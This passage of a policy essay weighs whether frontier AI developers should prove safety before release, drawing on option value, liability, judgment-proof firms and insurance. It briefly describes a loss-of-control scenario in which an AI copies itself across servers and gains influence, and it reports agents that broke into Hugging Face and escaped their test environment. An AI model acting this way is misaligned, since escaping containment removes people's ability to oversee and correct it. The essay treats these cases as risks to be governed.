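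Some officials are also suspicious of the large AI companies. According to Thomas, Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said in September 2026 that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that lobby for regulation while seeking exemptions from competition law. He did not name Anthropic, but Amodei had just asked for rivals to be allowed to coordinate a slower pace.

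Politicians can also misuse an approval power. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, warned that an FDA for AI would probably punish companies that the government disliked. Cato considers the danger especially great for AI because people use AI to express themselves.

Advocates reply that officials already control releases without a proper law. According to the Center for American Progress, the administration used export controls in June 2026 to end public access to two Anthropic models, effectively turning the White House's voluntary scheme into a licensing system. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* blames this kind of improvisation on the lack of actual regulation. A statute could at least limit officials' power, require them to publish their reasons and let companies appeal.

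Many of the advocates' proposals would also exempt small companies. The exemption would protect a start-up with a modest product, but not a new company that is about to catch up with the leaders, which is the rival the leaders have most reason to fear.

Moving the burden of proof to developers changes what a captured regulator can do. A regulator friendly to the industry can help it by doing nothing if the government has to prove danger. If developers have to prove safety instead, the same regulator can approve its friends' models on thin evidence and keep asking their competitors for more. The public would then have little extra safety and fewer companies to choose from. Independent auditors and published safety cases would make such favouritism easier to spot, though they wouldn't prevent it.

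Someone can distrust the gatekeeper and still support acting early and making developers carry the burden of proof. That distrust counts most against compulsion that depends on an official's discretion. Ball wants clear and stable regulation, and a person who shares his worry could support a law under which a court applied a public standard to every company.

### The facts in dispute

Part of this disagreement is about values. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a state should not restrict freedom on the strength of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and no test of a model will settle that. Much of the rest depends on the answers to these questions:

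1. How likely is a frontier model to cause harm that nobody can undo, and how much would waiting for proof reduce the chance?
2. Could the damage exceed what the developer and its insurers can pay?
3. How much more does a developer know about its model's dangers than outsiders do, and can it produce the missing evidence more cheaply?
4. How often could a regulator show that a model was dangerous before it hurt anyone?
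5. How well do tests and studies of a model's inner workings predict what it will do in ordinary use?
6. After a release, does the harm spread faster than the company can withdraw the model or defenders can adapt?
7. Do companies keep their safety promises when a rival is about to overtake them?
8. Do developers' own estimates of catastrophe contain real information about the models they are building?
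9. Can any developer of a highly capable model meet the burden today, and what would the attempt cost the public and new competitors?

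## Whether irreversible harm justifies waiting for proof

Advocates think it would be far worse for an authority to approve a dangerous model than to hold back a safe one. Bengio and colleagues write that the costs of being unprepared for AI's risks "far outweigh those of premature preparation".

### When one mistake is much worse than the other

Let G stand for the gain from approving a safe model and L for the loss from approving a dangerous one, and count a refusal as zero. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, approval brings an expected gain of (1 − p) × G and an expected loss of p × L. The gain is larger only when

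p < G / (G + L)

If G and L are equal, the authority should approve any model that is more likely to be safe than dangerous. If L is 100 times G, the authority should approve a model only when the probability of danger is below 1 in 101, or about 1 per cent.

The high standard of proof in criminal trials has a similar basis. According to an old legal maxim, it is better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffers. A juror who took the ratio literally would convict only if the probability of guilt was above 10/11, or about 91 per cent.

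Any risk threshold implies a ratio between the harm of a disaster and the benefit of the model. Wasil and colleagues suggest a limit of 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons, which makes sense if the harm would be about 100,000 times as large as the model's benefit. Their limit of 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock implies a ratio of about 1,000.

Unequal losses are a strong argument against requiring the government to show that a model is more likely dangerous than not. Under that rule, a model with a 40 per cent chance of causing a disaster a hundred times as large as its benefits would be allowed. Moving the burden of proof to the developer is one remedy, but the law could instead let the government stop any model with more than a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous. If everyone accepted the same estimate of that chance, the two remedies would have the same result.

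### What a delay is worth

The formula treats a refusal as final, but most advocates want the developer to wait for better evidence. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) worked out when such waiting is worthwhile, as did the economist Claude Henry in the same year. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) retells Arrow and Fisher's example of a virgin redwood forest, which the authorities could keep for recreation or open to loggers.

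If the authorities wait, loggers can still fell the forest should it turn out to be worth little, but nobody can put it back if people discover only after logging how much they valued it. Arrow and Fisher therefore count the lost choice as one of the costs of logging. Economists call the value of what people learn by postponing an irreversible commitment "quasi-option value". According to the OECD, it requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more.

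Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being safe and a 10% chance of being dangerous. Releasing it now would gain 10 if it is safe and lose 50 if it is dangerous. Waiting a year would reduce the gain to 9, because customers would have the model for less time.

| Choice | Result if safe (probability 0.9) | Result if dangerous (probability 0.1) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | +10 | −50 | 4 |
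| Wait, and discover any danger | +9 | 0 | 8.1 |
| Wait, discover nothing, then release | +9 | −50 | 3.1 |

A real delay might reveal some dangers and miss others. Waiting lowers the expected gain by 0.9, because it reduces the gain by 1 in the nine cases out of ten where the model is safe. If waiting always revealed a dangerous model, it would avoid an expected loss of 5. Waiting is therefore better only if the chance of detecting a dangerous model is above 0.9/5, or 18 per cent.

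The break-even formula alone would have favoured immediate release, because a 10 per cent chance of danger is below the threshold of 10/60, or about 17 per cent. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) show in *Quasi-Option Value* that, in cases like this, a decision-maker who ignores the chance to learn more will always understate the case for waiting.

They also stress that an irreversible action can still be the right one. If the year's delay cut the gain from 10 to 4, perhaps because a better model was about to replace this one, waiting would be worth at most 3.6. The developer should then release the model at once, even if a delay would reveal every danger.

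The 18 per cent figure holds only if the tests never flag a safe model as dangerous. If they wrongly flagged one safe model in ten, and the developer withheld those models, the chance of detecting a dangerous model would have to be above 34 per cent.

If the loss from a dangerous model were 500 instead of 50, releasing the model now would have an expected loss of 41, so nobody should do it. Nobody should release it a year later either, unless the tests would catch at least 84 per cent of dangerous models. With weaker tests, even a model that passed would be too risky. Harm on that scale is a reason for a higher standard of proof as well as for delay.

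### Delay has to produce knowledge

The two ways of waiting in the table take the same time and concern the same model, but people learn different things from them. Irreversibility alone is therefore no reason to wait, since a disaster that nobody could undo today would be just as hard to undo next year. Hospitals might use the time to repair their systems, but those repairs would also help against reversible harm.

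Fisher and Hanemann point out that gathering information usually takes a separate decision from choosing to wait. A six-month pause on all releases could end without anyone having studied whether the models are safe. But a developer that may not sell its model until it has presented evidence of safety has a reason to spend those months building the missing tests.

This supports requiring somebody to produce evidence, though not necessarily the developer, since a government laboratory could build the tests too. But nobody can meet that requirement if nobody knows how to build the tests. If the fifteen untested risks in the earlier example stay untested however long the company waits, the delay amounts to a refusal, and the authority must again compare G with L.

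Dean Ball's argument that Anthropic needed large-scale use of Fable to improve its safeguards is a serious challenge to the case for waiting. If people can learn about a danger only by releasing the model, they learn nothing by waiting. Fisher and Hanemann accept that this would strengthen the case for going ahead, at least in part. Their example is oil off the California coast, where a company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough to sell. But they think environmental damage is usually different, since biologists can study the medicinal properties of a forest's plants without anyone cutting the forest down.

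Some questions about an AI model can be answered before its release, and others mostly afterward. Testers can find out in a laboratory whether a model helps a beginner make a toxin, but a developer finds out whether customers will pay for it mostly by selling it. Safeguards against misuse are in between, because hired testers can imitate many attackers but may not match the ingenuity of millions of users.

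Even where developers must release a system to learn about it, a limited release may be enough. Fisher and Hanemann note that the right amount of development depends on how quickly the information gained from further development diminishes. If a thousand vetted users would find most of the flaws that a million would, the developer can start with the thousand and keep most of its ability to turn back.

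### Irreversible losses on both sides

Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, turned this reasoning into the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. It holds that when a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should accept a burden now, such as an expense or a delayed release, to keep the ability to prevent the harm later. A companion principle recommends special precautions against worst cases when the possible outcomes are catastrophic.

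Neither precaution in this sense nor the Rio Declaration of 1992, a well-known official statement of precaution, requires anyone to prove safety. The declaration states that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. Governments that accept it can't use uncertainty as an excuse for doing nothing, but they need not presume that an activity is harmful until someone shows it is safe.

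Sunstein objects to broader versions of the precautionary principle because they can forbid the measures they require. A country that burns less coal to protect the climate may build more nuclear reactors, which carry irreversible risks of their own. It also cannot recover the money it spends on the change. He concludes that regulators usually face "irreversibilities, not irreversibility".

Delaying AI can also cause irreversible harm. A model held back for a year might have helped chemists find a drug, and patients who die that year will not benefit when the drug arrives. Critics of slow drug approval make the same complaint. A licensing system can also be hard to undo. The rule requiring new airlines to prove a public need for their services lasted forty years.

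Both sides can appeal to the value of waiting. In the climate debate, people who wanted to "wait and learn" favored postponing regulation until the damage was clearer. Thierer makes a similar case for AI, asking for a concrete, near-term threat before the government intervenes. Advocates of requiring proof of safety want developers to wait instead. Which approach preserves more options depends on whether a premature release or a premature law would be harder to correct.

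Sunstein's objection defeats any rule that counts the losses on only one side, but it doesn't show that the losses are equal. A year's delay means losing a year of benefits, which may include saved lives. A permanent loss of control over AI could eliminate the benefits of every later year too. Sunstein himself thinks irreversible climate damage justifies irreversible spending to prevent it. A similar judgement about AI would require some idea of how likely the disaster is and how much a delay would reduce that probability.

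### When nobody knows the probability

An authority can sometimes decide without knowing p exactly. If the break-even point is 1 per cent and every credible estimate lies between 2 and 20 per cent, the authority should hold the model back. If the estimates run from 0.1 to 5 per cent, the formula doesn't settle the decision, and evidence that narrows the range is especially valuable.

When nobody can defend even a range of probabilities, some writers recommend the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein examines the rule in *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context* (2024), using an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Option A will bring you either $100 or a bullet, and option B either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the probabilities, B looks sensible.

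It looks sensible partly because the extra $50 matters so little. The philosopher John Rawls thought maximin suited situations where the probabilities are unknown, the worst outcome is unacceptable, and the person choosing cares little about the gains they give up. The last condition is doubtful for AI. Sunstein argues that eliminating AI's worst cases would also sacrifice extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Bengio and colleagues, who fear those worst cases, also think well-managed AI could help cure diseases and raise living standards. The condition is easier to meet if the choice is between releasing a model now and releasing it in six months.

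Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, describes AI as a prime example of a technology to which maximin should apply. He supported SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on frontier developers, as a small step in the right direction. But maximin would justify far more than basic requirements. If the worst outcome of building frontier AI is extinction, the rule favours never building it, as long as the worst outcome of going without it is less bad. Tokson accepts that the benefits of AI could outweigh the harms and make regulation unjustified, so in practice he also weighs gains against losses.

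He also thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong to treat the risk of extinction as impossible to estimate. He separately estimates the chances that people build an AI more capable than themselves, that its goals conflict with theirs, and that it then destroys them, and multiplies the results. Past cases, such as invasive species wiping out native animals, give some guidance. But the errors multiply too, so if each of the three estimates could be three times too high or too low, the answer could be wrong by a factor of 27 in either direction.

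In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) recommend handling this kind of uncertainty with margins of safety. Developers and governments would set limits low enough to allow for errors in the estimates, and err on the side of safety when data are scarce. This is normal engineering practice, but if the plausible estimates differ by a factor of several hundred, a margin wide enough to cover them all could rule out almost every model.

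A further difficulty is that the break-even probability keeps falling as the possible loss, L, grows. Suppose a model would save 1,000 lives if it is safe and kill all eight billion people if it is dangerous. Counting only lives, the developer should release it if the chance of danger is below about 1 in 8 million. Someone who also counts future generations, and puts their number at a thousand times today's population, would require the chance to be below about 1 in 8 billion. No test of a model could establish a probability that small, so a critic could block almost any product by describing a terrible enough outcome.

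A supporter of the model could use the same trick, claiming that the model has a tiny chance of preventing a pandemic that would otherwise kill everyone. If both claims count, the decision depends on which of two invented probabilities is larger.

Gardiner would count only realistic threats. For AI, a threat could count as realistic if someone can describe the steps from the model to the disaster and offer some evidence that each step is possible. A model that helps people make a dangerous virus would qualify, because testers can check whether it gives correct answers at each stage. The filter isn't perfect. Gardiner thought genetically modified crops were a good case for maximin, and Sunstein remarks that this example now looks badly out of date.

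As with any risk threshold, regulators would also have to apply the filter to the industry's combined risk, not only to each model's. Most advocates do not rely on tiny probabilities, since many researchers put the chance of a catastrophe from AI as a whole at several per cent or more.

### Which harms cannot be undone

Every loss is irreversible in the sense that the past cannot be changed. Sunstein points out that whether things can be restored often depends on how much it costs, and that some permanent losses, such as losing a wisdom tooth, need no special precautions. Deaths in car crashes are both permanent and serious, yet governments let companies sell cars. The distinctive danger in the AI debate is harm that continues after people recognise it and try to stop it.

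Much of the harm that AI does can be stopped and at least partly repaired. An employer can withdraw a hiring program that discriminates and reconsider the people it rejected. A bank can refund a customer who was defrauded with a cloned voice. A hospital can restore its records after a cyberattack, but it can't reverse the death of a patient who died while they were unavailable. If a false story swings an election, the harm is harder to repair because the winner may serve a full term, but voters can usually replace the winner at the next election.

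Publishing a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, is irreversible because the developer cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded. Theft has the same effect if the thief shares the weights. Any harm may still be reversible or unlikely, and a weak model's weights may do none. But if testers find a serious danger a month after release, the developer can no longer withdraw the model. Finding dangers before release is therefore much more valuable for open weights than for a model that runs only on the developer's computers.

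A pandemic is irreversible in a more direct way, because vaccines may eventually end it but cannot bring back the people it has killed. Health officials may be able to contain an outbreak in its first days. After that, the virus can go on spreading even if the developer shuts down the model that helped someone make it.

Loss of control ranges from minor escapes to permanent disaster. Bengio and colleagues describe how an AI system might copy itself across servers around the world, as computer worms do, and acquire money and influence until people could no longer intervene. That harm would be irreversible by definition, so the dispute is over how likely it is. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 escaped their test environment but did not put themselves permanently beyond human control.

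These differences affect when a developer should have to stop and provide evidence of safety. If a model runs on the developer's own computers and the main danger is misuse, the developer can still largely reverse a gradual release. Nobody can reverse the publication of open weights, so the evidence has to come before publication. If the danger is that the model might escape, the evidence has to come even earlier, before internal deployment.

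## Harm that no company can pay for and no insurer will cover

Money can make up for some harm that can't be undone. If a demolition crew knocks down the wrong house, a court can't bring the house back, but it can make the crew's employer pay for a new one. An employer who expects to pay will check the address. Zuckerberg and other opponents of licensing rely on this incentive to keep AI developers careful. Advocates reply that the incentive fails for the largest harms, because no developer could pay for them and no insurer will cover them.

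### When lawsuits are enough

The economist Steven Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, names four factors that determine whether lawsuits or regulation will control a risk better. One is whether the company understands its risks better than officials do. If it does, it makes sense to let the company choose its own precautions and pay for its mistakes. AI developers generally do know more about their models, which favours lawsuits.

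Liability is also usually cheaper to administer than regulation, because courts act only after an accident, while a regulator has to examine every company, careful or careless. For frontier AI the difference may be fairly small, because there are only a few developers to examine.

The advocates' case rests on the other two factors, which are whether the company could pay for all the harm it did and whether anyone would sue. Victims may not sue if they can't trace the harm to its source, or if each of them has lost only a little.

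Shavell thought the law already follows the four factors fairly well. It mostly leaves ordinary accidents to lawsuits and directly regulates serious hazards to health and the environment.

### The judgment-proof company

Suppose a developer has $50 billion in assets, and its new model has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion. A precaution that removed the risk for $200 million would be a bargain for society.

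But the company can't pay more than the $50 billion it owns, so its expected liability is 0.1 per cent of that, or $50 million. If it cares only about money, it won't spend $200 million to avoid a $50 million cost.

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, expresses the problem in a formula. Let x be the company's spending on care, p(x) the chance of an accident at that level of care, h the harm, y the company's assets, and q the chance that victims sue. The company chooses x to minimise

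x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

where min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. Society would want it to minimise x + p(x) × h. The two agree only if a lawsuit is certain and the company can pay in full.

Once the harm exceeds the company's assets, a worse disaster costs the company nothing extra. If an emergency plan has a 0.1 per cent chance of being needed and would cut the damage from $1 trillion to $100 billion, it is worth $900 million to society but nothing to the company, which would be bankrupt either way. The incentive is weaker still if victims might be unable to sue. If they had only an even chance of bringing their case, the company's expected liability would fall to $25 million.

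In Shavell's model, regulation works better than lawsuits when either the company's assets or the chance of a lawsuit is low enough. But the regulator doesn't know each company's circumstances, so it sets one standard for all of them, which is too strict for some and too lax for others. The best policy is therefore to use both, unless the threat of lawsuits is so weak that it adds nothing. When both are used, the regulator can set a lower standard than it otherwise would, because the threat of lawsuits leads the more dangerous companies to exceed it.

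In this economic model, regulation means requiring a set level of care. An official could order the company to buy the $200 million precaution without asking it to prove that its AI model was safe. The judgment-proof problem therefore supports early action but does not settle who should bear the burden of proof.

### How much a large developer could pay

The largest developers are richer than the company in the example. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand. If it faced the same 0.1 per cent chance of a trillion-dollar disaster and could pay only that cash, its expected liability would be $131 million, still too little to justify the precaution.

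The owners could lose more than the company's cash, however. Media reports have valued Anthropic at between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. With a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $1.5 trillion in a bankruptcy, owners would have an expected loss of $1.5 billion and would gladly spend $200 million to avoid it. For a company this valuable, the textbook problem almost disappears at $1 trillion of harm, as long as a court would hold the company responsible and its managers protect its long-term value.

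A company is less likely to be able to pay for the harm it causes if the disaster is bigger or the company is poorer. American agencies value a life at more than $10 million when they weigh the costs and benefits of a rule, so a pandemic that killed a million people would count as more than $10 trillion of harm. A high share price gives owners a reason to avoid a catastrophe, but it does less to ensure that victims are compensated, because few investors would pay much for a company that had just caused one.

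Developers can pay for nearly all the harm that people have blamed on AI so far. Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors is little more than 1 per cent of its cash. After the July break-in, Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million in computing power, according to the CSIS paper *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. Developers could even pay for some harms that campaigners call catastrophic. The model bill in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) uses that word for an event that kills 100 people or does $1 billion of property damage. A company with $131 billion could pay for many such events.

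A developer that can afford to pay for the harm its model causes may still never have to. If a criminal uses a model to plan an attack, his victims may not know which model he used, or be able to show that he would have failed without it. They may therefore be unable to win a lawsuit, however rich the developer is.

### What insurers did in 2026

Insurance could pay for harm that a developer can't afford to cover, and an insurer with a lot to lose would want to check the model first. But in 2026 many insurers were taking steps to avoid covering AI risks.

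The Insurance Services Office writes standard wording that insurers across the United States use in their business policies. Its optional exclusion of generative AI from general liability policies took effect on 1 January 2026. The broadest version removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury arising from generative AI. Rosanes writes in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that a builder who used AI for a single cost estimate might find a later claim on the project excluded.

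Rosanes also reports that by 31 July Trades Coverage, a company that sells insurance, had found 4,078 records of these exclusions in 49 states and the District of Columbia, of which 2,369 were in force. The records are filings with state regulators, not policies, and an insurer that files an exclusion does not have to use it. AIG, for example, has filed one but says it has no current plans to apply it. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* describes the rollout as limited so far, and advises businesses to worry more about older exclusions that an insurer could stretch to apply to AI.

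The count is also weak support for the advocates because most of these policies belong to ordinary businesses that use AI. A builder losing cover for a faulty estimate is a real problem for the builder, but it is little evidence about whether a frontier developer could pay for a disaster.

The limits on developers' own cover are more relevant. In October 2025 OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, insures against errors by AI models for up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. That limit is one twenty-thousandth of the harm in the example. In the same article, the head of Testudo, an AI insurer, says the biggest companies are willing to buy billions of dollars of cover but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth".

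Anthropic gave investors a similar warning in October 2026, in the registration statement for its stock-market listing. According to National Law Review, the company wrote that a catastrophic AI incident could do so much harm that any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might lack the capacity or expertise to cover it. Companies selling shares have a legal reason to list every risk they can think of, and a finance professor quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* says that long lists are common. The warning is therefore poor evidence that a catastrophe is likely, but it is better evidence that insurance for one is scarce, because brokers and insurers describe the same shortage.

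### Why insurers hold back

One reason insurers won't cover some harms is that the losses are correlated. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, and each has a 1 per cent chance of losing $1 million this year. The insurer expects to pay about $100 million. If the losses are independent, the bill will rarely exceed $130 million, so the insurer needs only a modest reserve.

Now suppose that all 10,000 customers use the same AI model, and the only danger is a 1 per cent chance of a defect that hits all of them at once. The expected bill is still $100 million, but the actual bill will be either nothing or $10 billion. Adding customers increases the largest possible bill. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers cannot afford a mistake by one AI provider that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses".

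Insurers also lack data. They know roughly what a warehouse fire costs, but AI losses vary widely. CSIS lists examples ranging from 812 Canadian dollars, for a mistake by Air Canada's chatbot, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. Insurers often can't see which models a customer uses or how it supervises them, so they struggle to charge careless customers more. CSIS considers this lack of information the most basic obstacle, and recommends a national database of AI incidents and licensed private bodies to check companies' systems. Fathom, the non-profit that developed the idea of licensed bodies, sponsored the research.

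The size of the losses would be a problem even if they were independent and insurers had excellent data. American property and casualty insurers together hold somewhat more than $1 trillion of capital, which has to back all their existing policies on homes, cars and factories. A single trillion-dollar claim would use up most or all of it.

The lack of data should become less of a problem over time, at least for common accidents. The insurance-law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that fears about AI's insurability would prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because existing policies already pay some claims and a specialist market would develop. There are signs of such a market. The insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven kinds of policy in June, and two newer companies offer limits of $25 million and $50 million. Insurance against cyberattacks developed in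 a similar way, with exclusions followed by specialist policies, but the market took about twenty years to mature.

Experience will help insurers much less with catastrophes, because an insurer can't build up a claims history for an event that would ruin it the first time. Bloomberg Law notes that some of the new policies exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain. That could rule out the most advanced models.

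### Making the developer pay more often, or earlier

A person injured by a company in the United States usually has to prove that the company was careless. Strict liability removes that requirement. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the examples of blasting dynamite and keeping a tiger. People who do either must pay for the harm they cause, even if they took reasonable care. Weil thinks the law should treat frontier AI in much the same way.

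The Future of Life Institute's bill would make AI developers liable for catastrophic harm. A developer couldn't defend itself by claiming that its model had acted on its own, and it couldn't use contracts to shift liability to smaller companies. If several frontier developers had contributed to the model, victims could collect the full damages from any of them. A developer that published a model's weights would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years.

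In Shavell's formula, strict liability raises the chance that victims win, which is a large improvement when the developer can afford to pay for the harm. But it does little about the limit on the developer's assets, except that a second developer might add money, so the company in the example would still refuse to buy the precaution.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil tries to get around that limit by making companies pay for some of the disaster before it happens. He argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in scenarios where compensation would not be feasible, and that courts should therefore award punitive damages, which go beyond what the victim lost, in smaller cases related to the larger risk.

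Suppose the $50 billion company also has a 5 per cent chance of causing a smaller accident, with $1 billion of damage. The trillion-dollar disaster would leave $950 billion of damage unpaid, and a 0.1 per cent chance of that has an expected cost of $950 million. If a court added $19 billion to the damages for the smaller accident, the company would expect to pay an extra $950 million, equal to the expected unpaid damage. It would then be willing to spend $200 million on a precaution that prevented both events.

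This works only if smaller accidents are common enough. If the chance were 1 per cent instead of 5, the court would have to add $95 billion, more than the company owns. The award in the example may also be unconstitutional, because it is nineteen times the compensation, and the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be acceptable.

Weil also concedes that companies might prevent the smaller accidents without making a catastrophe much less likely. In the example, a fix that stopped only the smaller accident would save the company $1 billion in expected damages and leave the disaster just as probable. He would therefore allow the extra damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective way of preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk. A court would have to decide whether it would, and estimate the chance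 of a disaster that had never happened. A licensing authority would need to make the same estimate but could do so without waiting for an accident.

Besides punitive damages, Weil proposes strict liability and insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to a Harvard College (2026) notice for one of his talks. He wants liability to be the centre of AI policy, and wrote *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) in reply to three researchers who thought liability should mostly fill gaps until regulation arrived. Shavell's model supports Weil's view when a company can pay for most of the harm it causes, and the three researchers' view when it can't.

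### Compulsory insurance and public money

Yoshua Bengio has called for governments to make AI companies carry liability insurance, as nuclear operators do. A developer that needed insurance before releasing a model would have to convince an insurer that the risk was acceptable. This would in effect put the burden of proof on the developer and let a private company decide whether the developer had met it.

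The insurer would judge the model's safety carefully only if it had enough to lose. If the policy limit is $50 million, a 0.1 per cent chance of a trillion-dollar disaster costs the insurer an expected $50,000. No insurer would spend millions of dollars investigating the model to avoid an expected loss of that size. But if the law required $1 trillion of cover, no insurer could sell it, so the requirement would be a ban.

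Experience with insuring against cyberattacks is also discouraging. In research that CSIS discusses, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, made only shallow checks on customers' security, and routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which may have helped finance more attacks.

Nuclear power shows how a government can deal with a risk that is too large for insurers. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, after insurers refused to cover commercial reactors at a price power companies could pay. Each operator buys private insurance, the whole industry contributes to a second layer of coverage after a serious accident, and the federal government backs both. The law also caps the operators' total liability, now at roughly $16 billion. Japan's government expects the 2011 Fukushima accident to cost more than 20 trillion yen, several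 times that cap.

Congress allowed nuclear power even though it wasn't fully insurable, which weakens any claim that society should forbid whatever insurers won't cover. But it also requires operators to show that their reactors are safe enough before they can get a licence, rather than relying on liability alone. Because the cap on liability weakens an operator's incentive to be careful, safety depends more on the licence.

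A July 2026 report from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an insurance start-up, and its partners outlines an AI version of this system, with about $500 million of private cover and an industry fund in the low tens of billions of dollars. After a trillion-dollar disaster, taxpayers would still have to cover more than 95 per cent of the losses, or victims would go uncompensated for them.

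CSIS recommends that the government prepare a backstop of this kind but pay only after the industry's own money runs out, so that developers and insurers still bear some of the losses. A backstop helps victims and may persuade insurers to sell more cover for smaller losses. It does not make developers more careful, and may make them less careful if they no longer fear the largest claims. A government that promises to pay for a disaster therefore has the same reason as any insurer to ask for evidence of safety beforehand. Insurers usually expect the applicant to supply that evidence, which gives advocates a modest argument for putting the burden of proof on the developer.

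### What no payment can reach

Public money could cover some harms that would bankrupt a developer. The United States spent roughly $5 trillion on Covid relief, so it could spend $1 trillion to rebuild after an attack on banks or power grids, at great cost to taxpayers.

No fund could cover mass deaths or a permanent loss of human control over AI. Developers would also escape paying for harm that nobody could trace to them. If a terrorist used a freely downloadable model to help make a virus, investigators might never learn which model it was.

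Weil's punitive damages could still influence some of these risks in advance, but only if smaller accidents happen first. Loss of control may well cause such accidents, and the break-in at Hugging Face is the sort of event a court could use. An engineered pandemic might come without warning, because the first successful attack could be the catastrophe itself, and there would be no earlier case in which a court could have made the developer pay for the risk.

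## Whether the developer's better knowledge should decide who carries the burden

Advocates argue that the developer of a frontier model should have to supply the evidence that the model is safe, because the developer built it and can test it more easily than anyone else. An insurer asks a homeowner about the wiring for a similar reason, since the homeowner can go and look, while the insurer would have to send somebody.

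### The cheapest source of evidence

Legal economists would often give the burden of proof to the least-cost evidence producer, the party that can generate the relevant evidence most cheaply. American courts do this in some cases. If a warehouse returns your furniture damaged, a court will presume carelessness unless the warehouse shows otherwise, because its staff are the ones who know what happened. In a dispute over unpaid tax, the taxpayer has to support his own figures. Someone who claims to have repaid a debt has to prove it, since he can keep a receipt, whereas the lender would struggle to prove that no money arrived.

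*Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* (Hay and Spier, 1997) works out when this practice saves money. In the model, both sides know what the evidence shows, and the court sees either all of it or none. The side with the burden presents the evidence only if it supports their case, and the other side presents nothing. The expected cost of giving a side the burden is therefore that side's cost of presenting the evidence, multiplied by the probability that the evidence supports their case.

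Suppose a decisive safety test costs the developer $1 million and an outsider $20 million, and let p be the probability that the model is dangerous. A regulator who has to prove danger will present evidence only about dangerous models, at an expected cost of p × $20 million. A developer who has to prove safety will present evidence only about safe ones, at an expected cost of (1 − p) × $1 million. Giving the developer the burden is cheaper only if

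p × 20 > (1 − p) × 1

which means that p must be above 1 in 21, or about 4.8 per cent. If dangerous models are rarer than that, it costs less to let the regulator prove the occasional exception, even at twenty times the price. Hay and Spier use similar reasoning to explain why courts usually leave the burden with the person who sues, since most people obey the law most of the time.

But this calculation assumes the regulator already knows which models are dangerous. To find out whether an untested model is dangerous, the regulator would have to run the test and pay $20 million whatever the result. Getting the evidence from the developer would then cost less at any value of p.

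### What the developer has that outsiders lack

The $20 million is an invented figure, but outsiders do work at a real disadvantage.

| What the developer holds | What it helps people find out |
|---|---|
| The model's weights | What happens inside the model, and what it can do once someone has trained away its refusals |
| Training data | Whether the model learned from dangerous material, or had already seen the test questions |
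| Unreleased checkpoints, which are copies saved during training | When an ability or a bad habit first appeared |
| Usage logs | How customers use and misuse the model |
| Staff | Which problems came up during training, and how the company dealt with them |
| Computing power | How the model behaves over thousands of long tests |

Hatheway (2026) reports in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that private owners control nearly 80 per cent of the world's AI computing power and that nearly 70 per cent of new PhDs in AI go straight to companies. The think tank IFP says that companies keep much of what they know about their best models secret from competitors, and that policymakers receive only infrequent, sanitised briefings.

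However, governments know more than developers about some dangers. A company can find out whether its model will describe how to make a virus, but a government laboratory may be better able to judge whether the instructions would work. IFP expects the Department of Energy or the Department of Homeland Security to help build tests for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In a June 2026 executive order, President Trump told three federal officials, including the director of the National Security Agency, to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. If the burden always fell on whoever could most easily produce the evidence, the developer would carry it on some questions and the government on others.

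### Paying to check the developer's answer

A regulator can't rely on the developer's test until someone has checked it. If a reviewer could check it by going through the records and rerunning a sample for $2 million, the test and the check would together cost $3 million, far less than the $20 million it would cost an outsider to run the whole test. If the only reliable check were for an outsider to repeat the whole test, the total would be $21 million, and the regulator would do better to skip the developer's test.

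Another option is to repeat the whole test on one model in five, chosen at random. This would cost an average of $5 million a model. But if a false result were worth $500 million to a developer with a one-in-five chance of being caught, only a fine above $2.5 billion would make cheating unprofitable. The RAISE Act's highest penalty is $3 million.

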